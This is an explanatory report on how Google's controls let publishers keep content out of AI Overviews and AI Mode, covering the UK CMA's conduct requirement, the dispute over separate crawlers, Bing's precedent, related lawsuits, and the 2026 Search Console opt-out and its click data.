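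The concessions show that Google could have built an opt-out. Complexity may explain why no control was ready when AI Overviews launched in May 2024. It is a less convincing explanation for the next 20 months, because Google had listed a grounding opt-out among its options before the launch but announced work on one only when the CMA intervened.

Google identified only one firm technical limit, which was on removing content already added to its models. This limit does not affect grounding. The CMA accepted it and required Google only to exclude content from future training.

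### One crawler or several

Cloudflare and many news publishers wanted the CMA to go further and make Google use separate crawlers. Under one proposal the CMA considered, Google would have one crawler for search indexing, a second for training and fine-tuning, and a third for grounding. The gardening site could then allow the first and block the other two in robots.txt, as it can already block OpenAI's GPTBot.

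Palmieri and Hufnagel blamed the problem on Google's use of Googlebot for several purposes. Under any control run by Google, a site has to let Googlebot in and trust Google to follow the site's instructions later. With separate crawlers, the site could block the AI crawlers itself, using a firewall if they ignored robots.txt. They also argued that the shared crawler gives Google an advantage over other AI companies. Over two months, Googlebot reached about 1.8 times as many different pages in Cloudflare's sample as GPTBot did, and 167 times as many as the crawler of the AI search company Perplexity.

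DMG Media had commercial reasons for supporting separate crawlers. With them, it could see from its server logs how often Google collected an article for each purpose, which would help it set a price. It could also use services such as Cloudflare's "pay-per-crawl", which lets a site charge a crawler for access. Cloudflare therefore had an interest in the outcome too. The News Media Association, by contrast, wanted separate crawlers only as a fallback if Google's controls failed.

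Google called the proposal "an extreme structural remedy" that could double the crawling of sites that wanted to appear in both Search and AI products. It put its direct costs at more than £150 million a year and expected to spend hundreds of millions of dollars retraining its models on separately collected data. It also estimated that websites and their hosting companies would together face costs of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Google acknowledged that such costs are very difficult to forecast.

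The CMA made its own rough estimate of what a separate Google AI crawler would cost websites. Google's index holds about 100 million gigabytes. In July 2025 OpenAI's crawlers operated at about 30% of Googlebot's scale, so the CMA assumed that the new crawler would fetch 30% of the index each month, or 360 million gigabytes a year. At 12 US cents a gigabyte, this would cost about $43 million a year. The CMA assumed that the cost would begin in the second year, spread it over five years and discounted it, which gave about £25 million a year. If the crawler fetched twice as much, the cost would be about £50 million a year.

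This estimate depends on how many sites would allow the new crawler. Palmieri and Hufnagel argued that crawling might fall because many sites would block the new crawler. DMG Media and Guardian Media Group did not expect a material increase in their own server load. The CMA replied that even small costs per site would add up across Google's index.

Supporters of separation also pointed out that Google already runs many crawlers, but the CMA did not think this showed that separation would be cheap. In May 2025, Googlebot made about half of all web crawls, while Google's image crawler made 3.3% and its other crawlers together made 4.3%, so none of the extra crawlers came close to covering the whole web.

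The CMA chose between the two remedies on cost only because it considered them comparably effective, and its rules require it to choose the less burdensome of two equally effective options. It considered them comparable because a separate crawler controls how Google collects a page but not how Google uses it afterwards. Google could still pass a page from its search crawler to an AI model unless it kept the data apart internally. The regulator would therefore have to check Google's internal systems under either remedy.

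That is a good answer to the claim that separate crawlers would guarantee compliance. It answers the point about visibility less fully, because separate crawlers would show publishers when Google collected their pages for AI, which a setting run by Google does not. The CMA thought publishers did not need this information to make a meaningful choice, but DMG Media wanted it largely to sell access.

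Because the crawler was shared, publishers could not create a choice themselves at the point of collection and depended on Google to offer one. The shared crawler does not explain why Google withheld that choice, since offering it did not require a second crawler, as Google-Extended had shown.

### What Microsoft did with Bing

Microsoft faced the same problem earlier. In 2023 it added Bing Chat, an AI assistant, to its search engine, and some people complained that the assistant was revealing paywalled content. In April that year, Fabrice Canel of Bing hinted at separate controls for search and chat, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Working On Content Controls For Bing Search vs Bing Chat* (2023).

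Microsoft announced the controls in September 2023, eight months before Google launched AI Overviews in the US. If a site marked a page "noarchive", Microsoft kept the page in Bing's search results but did not use it in Bing Chat's answers or to train its AI models. If the site used "nocache" instead, the page could still appear in Bing Chat, but Microsoft used only its address, title and snippet.

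Like Google, Microsoft gave new meanings to old tags, including noarchive, which had previously told search engines not to offer searchers a stored copy of a page. Losing that copy did a site little harm, whereas Google's nosnippet removed the text that persuades people to click. An opt-out could therefore reuse an old tag without doing a site much harm.

Microsoft also did this without separate crawlers. Palmieri and Hufnagel acknowledge that Bingbot collects pages for both search and AI, although a trade association told the CMA that Microsoft used separate crawlers. Microsoft told the CMA that requiring Google to separate its crawlers would be disproportionate.

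The comparison with Bing is limited because Bing Chat was a separate chat interface, more like AI Mode than a summary placed above ordinary results. Bing is also much smaller than Google, so Microsoft risked less if publishers withdrew, and publishers had less reason to fear refusing. Microsoft's tags show that a search engine could separate the two uses in 2023, but they don't show how much work Google would have needed to do the same.

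### Cases in the US and the European Union

In September 2025, Judge Mehta refused to order a publisher opt-out in the US government's monopoly case against Google. He did not endorse Google's controls, and his ruling left publishers free to challenge them in their own cases. Google appealed in January 2026 and the government in February.

Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google in a federal court in Washington later that September. Penske alleges that Google makes publishers supply content for AI answers as a condition of appearing in Search. This is close to the CMA's concern about tying, but Penske would have to prove it under US competition law. Unlike the government's case, Penske's is about the link between Search and AI answers, so a court that reached the merits would have to rule on that link. Cooper and Arnao listed the lawsuit among ongoing cases in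 February 2026, along with a similar complaint by Chegg, an online education company.

The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 9 December 2025 into whether Google used publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them appropriately or letting them refuse without losing access to Search. Opening an investigation is not a finding that Google broke the law. In its June 2026 decision, the CMA still referred to possible developments in the Commission's case.

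## What the control released in 2026 shows about the earlier ones

While those cases were still open, Google released the Search generative AI control, which lets site owners opt out of AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI summaries in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. Owners can do this in Search Console without editing their sites. Comparing the new control with the older ones shows what they lacked, and its rollout gives some evidence of how hard the missing part was to build.

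### Include, exclude or inherit

Search Console divides a website into "properties". A domain property covers every address under a domain name, while a URL-prefix property covers only addresses that start in a particular way, such as those in one folder. The owner of a property can choose among three settings, which Google describes on its help page for the control:

- *Include* lets Google link to the content in its AI features and use it to ground answers.
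- *Exclude* stops both uses, so the site gets no traffic from those features.
- *Inherit* copies the setting of the property above and follows any later change to it.

Sites are included by default. A property nested under another starts on "inherit", so if nobody at a site changes the setting, Google can still use all of its content in AI answers.

Suppose the gardening site uses the address example.com. Its owner wants to keep the articles out of AI answers but also runs a plant nursery, and thinks that links in AI answers might bring in customers. The owner excludes the whole domain and then includes the nursery's folder:

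| Property | Setting | Available for AI answers? |
|---|---|---|
| example.com | exclude | no |
| https://example.com/articles/ | inherit | no |
| https://example.com/nursery/ | include | yes |
| https://example.com/nursery/spring-sale/ | inherit | yes |

A property set to inherit takes its setting from the closest property above it whose owner has made a choice, so the spring sale pages follow the nursery's setting. If the owner later includes the whole domain again, the articles become available for AI answers, but the nursery's setting doesn't change.

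Google does not treat https://www.example.com/ as the parent of https://example.com/, so excluding the first does not exclude the second. The domain property is above both, so it is the safer place to set a choice for the whole site.

On a large site, different teams may manage different properties, and a team can override the company's choice for its own folder. In October, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice* that the owner of the top-level domain now sees a notification when this happens.

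Google generally removes excluded content from AI answers within one or two days. It attributes longer delays to caching and the time changes take to spread through its systems. A new nosnippet tag could take months to work because Googlebot has to revisit the page first. Google does not mention such a wait for the 2026 control, so it apparently applies the setting to pages it has already stored. Two days is still slow for a news story that gets most of its readers on the first day, but a publisher can exclude its news folder in advance.

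### Does the new control meet the three conditions?

The first condition is that a control must keep content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google promises that these features will not link to an excluded site and that content crawled from the site won't be "eligible to be used as an input" for their answers. The nosnippet rule covers only "direct input", so the new promise is at least as broad. But it applies to content that Google crawled from the excluded site and does not mention copies on other sites. If a news agency excluded its site, its story could still reach an overview through a newspaper that published it.

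The second condition is that the page's ordinary listing and snippet stay intact. Google doesn't mention the ordinary snippet on its help page, but writes there that the setting affects only certain AI features and is not a "ranking or inclusion signal affecting other parts of Search". The snippet under a normal result is one of those other parts. Owners can check this by looking at their results, whereas they cannot see what text Google gives to a model.

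Google also promised in its June announcement that the setting would not be a ranking signal outside the AI features. This promise meets the third condition but, like the assurance about Google-Extended, it rules out only direct use of the setting in ranking, not an indirect effect through lost clicks.

On paper, the new control is the first to meet all three conditions. In the earlier traffic example, a site received 80,000 clicks a month from ordinary results while overviews were present. Suppose links inside the AI features bring it another 4,000. If the site uses nosnippet and recovers none of the clicks it lost to overviews, it keeps 44,000. With the new control, it loses the 4,000 and keeps the 80,000. The 44,000 depends on the rough 45% estimate from Google's 2019 experiment, but the site would lose fewer clicks with the new control even if the true loss from nosnippet were much smaller.

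### What exclusion does not cover

The setting does not affect training, which owners still have to refuse through Google-Extended. In 2027, Google plans to support a shared industry signal for refusing training, but this will not merge the two controls. Schwartz quotes Google's John Mueller as saying that Google will treat the signal as a block on Google-Extended unless the site gives a separate instruction for Google-Extended. Because Google-Extended also covers the Gemini assistant's grounded answers, a site that used only the signal to refuse training would also be left out of those answers.

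Google may also use excluded content to help its systems interpret the language of queries and web pages. This use supports ordinary search, so a site that refused it might make its pages harder to find. The setting doesn't override an owner's choices in services such as Merchant Center, where shops supply product information to Google. If the nursery sends its catalogue to Merchant Center, excluding its website may not keep the catalogue out of AI features.

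The control is also less precise than nosnippet. An owner can exclude a folder, but Google does not yet offer a setting for single pages. To exclude one popular guide, the gardening site could move it to its own folder, which would change its address. It could instead add nosnippet to the guide, but that tag also removes the ordinary preview (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining nosnippet*).

One choice covers both AI Overviews and AI Mode, as some publishers had feared. Google also expects to change the list of features the control covers, so an owner who excludes a site today has to check whether the choice applies to features Google adds later.

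### From a UK test to worldwide release

Google began testing the control with a small group of UK website owners on 3 June 2026, the day the CMA imposed its rule. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond UK Sites* (2026) reported that some owners in the US and elsewhere could see it by 9 July. Google made it available to all websites worldwide on 31 August, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) and Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide*. Schwartz's *Google Updates Control What You Share With Google Search Doc* (2026) reported that by late October, Google's general guide to controlling what a site shares with Search listed the control beside the older tags.

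The CMA's rule covers AI answers shown to people in the UK, so it did not require a worldwide release, although publishers anywhere can benefit from it. Google could have kept an American newspaper out of AI answers in the UK and continued to use its articles in the US. Google may have released the control worldwide because one setting for everyone would be simpler to build and explain, or because it expected other regulators, such as the European Commission, to ask for the same thing.

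### What the CMA requires, and when

The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2026) sets out the publisher conduct requirement in full. Most of the requirement took effect on 3 December 2026, six months after the CMA imposed it. Google has until 3 March 2027 to provide page-level control over grounding in Search AI features. The table compares the main duties with what Google had released by early December.

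| Duty | In force from | What Google had released |
|---|---|---|
| Effective controls over training and grounding, inside and outside Search | 3 December 2026 | the new control for grounding in Search, Google-Extended for the rest |
| Control over grounding in Search AI features by directory | 3 December 2026 | separate settings for folders |
| The same control by page | 3 March 2027 | nosnippet, which also removes the ordinary snippet |
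| Clear explanations of how Google uses content and what each control does | 3 December 2026 | help pages, including a rewritten page on Google-Extended |
| Clear and detailed figures on how people engage with content in Search AI features | 3 December 2026 | impressions from June, clicks from December |
| Reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately | 3 December 2026 | more links within AI answers |
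| No penalty for using the controls | 3 December 2026 | a promise not to use the new setting as a ranking signal |

Google must also update the controls as its AI products change, and it must not try to get around a publisher's refusal by getting the same content elsewhere. The requirement lasts until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or ends it sooner.

The ban on penalties goes further than Google's promise about ranking. Google may not downrank publishers for opting out or "otherwise" disadvantage them in ordinary search, which would include giving them worse snippets. Until December, publishers had only Google's promise to rely on. The CMA can now investigate and take enforcement action if Google breaks the rule.

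*Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen* (Dobler, 2026) reported on 30 November that Google would have to disclose clicks from AI Overviews for UK users from 3 December. On 1 December, two days before the deadline, Google began adding click figures to Search Console for sites worldwide. It announced them in *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026) and presented them as a way to help sites reach more people.

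The new figures alone do not establish that Google complies. The CMA asked for "clear and detailed metrics". But according to *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026), Google groups searches into topics and does not list individual queries, because many are unique and could threaten users' privacy. Google must also send the CMA regular compliance reports, which will give the regulator more evidence than the public features do.

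### Choosing without click data

For the first six months, site owners had to use the control without knowing how many visits they would give up. In June, the new reports counted impressions, meaning how often people saw links to a site in AI features (Google, *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*, 2026). They did not include clicks, a gap Southern noted within days of the launch in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* (2026). Google evidently had click data, because by July it was citing billions of clicks a week from its AI features, as Search Engine Roundtable observed.

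When Google released the figures on 1 December, it reported that half of the sites that appear in its AI features every day had a better click-through rate (clicks divided by impressions) in those features than across Search as a whole. The first outside checks were less favourable. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) reported on ten sites whose combined rate in AI Overviews and AI Mode was less than half their rate in web search. A day later, *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) described a wide range of results, with some site owners reporting better rates from AI features and others worse.

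These results can all be correct. Google counted large and small sites equally, and by its own figure half of the sites did not have a higher rate in AI features. Ten sites are also far too few to represent the web.

Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, examined a group of websites, including several publishers. For the typical site, AI features accounted for a noticeable minority of clicks from web search, usually with a lower click-through rate than the site's overall average. Between the two periods compared, impressions in AI features rose on every site, while click-through rates fell on most. Wilson-Beales acknowledges that these sites are not a fair sample.

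Click-through rates are also the wrong measure for deciding whether to opt out, because an overview might steadily send a site visitors and still take away more than it sends. To find out, an owner has to compare the same searches with and without the overview, as Agarwal and Sen did in their field experiment, but Search Console doesn't allow that comparison.

Wilson-Beales recommends a simpler first step, adding up a site's AI clicks from Search and Discover to find the traffic it would risk by opting out. The actual loss may be smaller because some of those readers might click the ordinary listing instead, and the total doesn't count readers the site might win back. There may be few of them, since the overview usually remains after a site opts out. Google warns owners that content from other sites will stay in its AI features and "may appear similar to yours".

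Because the control works by folder, a large publisher could measure the effect of opting out by excluding some sections, leaving similar ones in, and comparing their total search traffic over the following weeks. The comparison would reflect both the clicks lost from AI features and any regained through ordinary results, though a few weeks might be too short to detect an indirect effect on ranking.

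### Top Stories inside AI Overviews

News publishers that opt out may also lose their place in Top Stories, the row of headlines that Google shows for current events. That place can matter a great deal to a newspaper. *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Top Stories Spot* (Southern, July 2026) reported that Google was placing these rows inside AI Overviews. According to data that Wilson-Beales cites, when UK searches on trending news produced a Top Stories row, it was inside the overview in a substantial minority of cases.

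It is unclear from Google's rules whether an excluded newspaper would keep its place in such a row. Google promises that links to excluded sites won't appear in its AI features, which suggests that the newspaper would lose its place. But Google also promises that exclusion won't affect other parts of Search, and the row may count as one of those because Top Stories existed long before AI Overviews. Google has not confirmed that excluded sites lose the placement.

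If they do, the control would not fully meet the second condition for news publishers, because those that opted out of AI answers would lose a link they previously had in ordinary search. The CMA's ban on penalties might not help them, because it applies to "general search outside of search generative AI features", and Google could argue that a row inside an overview falls outside the ban. Publishers have a better argument under the duty to adapt the controls as AI features evolve. They could say that an opt-out is no longer effective if Google can move ordinary links into an AI feature, so that publishers who opt out lose those links too.

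A similar problem could arise with any other part of the results page that Google moves into an AI answer.

### Could Google have built it earlier?

The release shows that by mid-2026 Google could index a page, rank it and show its snippet while keeping it out of AI answers. Google offered the control to every website within three months of starting to test it.

It is harder to tell how much work the control took. Google said on 28 January that it was exploring an opt-out, and started the test 18 weeks later. If its engineers began in January, they had a first version in about four months. But they may have begun earlier, since Google's staff had listed a grounding opt-out among their options in April 2024. The CMA's decision to designate Google in October 2025 could also have prompted some preparation.

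A working control in 2026 does not prove that Google could have built the same one as easily in 2023 or 2024. AI Overviews was a new product that Google was still changing, and AI Mode did not exist until 2025. Google may since have built systems that the control depends on, such as a common way to apply a site's choice to every AI feature. It may also have assigned more people to the project after the CMA proposed a legal requirement.

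Even so, the central technical problem was probably not new. To honour nosnippet, one of the older controls, Google's systems already had to check for a publisher's instruction before giving a page to the model, probably as early as April 2024. The new control could use the same kind of filter, but it also needed an instruction that did not remove the snippet, a place to record it, and rules for applying it across a site. Adding these could be a large project for a search engine of Google's size.

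The page-level version may provide better evidence. Google already reads nosnippet on individual pages, yet it asked for nine months to build a page-level form of the new control. It may have had good technical reasons, or it may have asked for more time than it needed, which will look more likely if Google releases the feature well before March 2027. The best evidence about 2024 would be Google's engineering estimates from that year, but the slides the Justice Department posted contain none.
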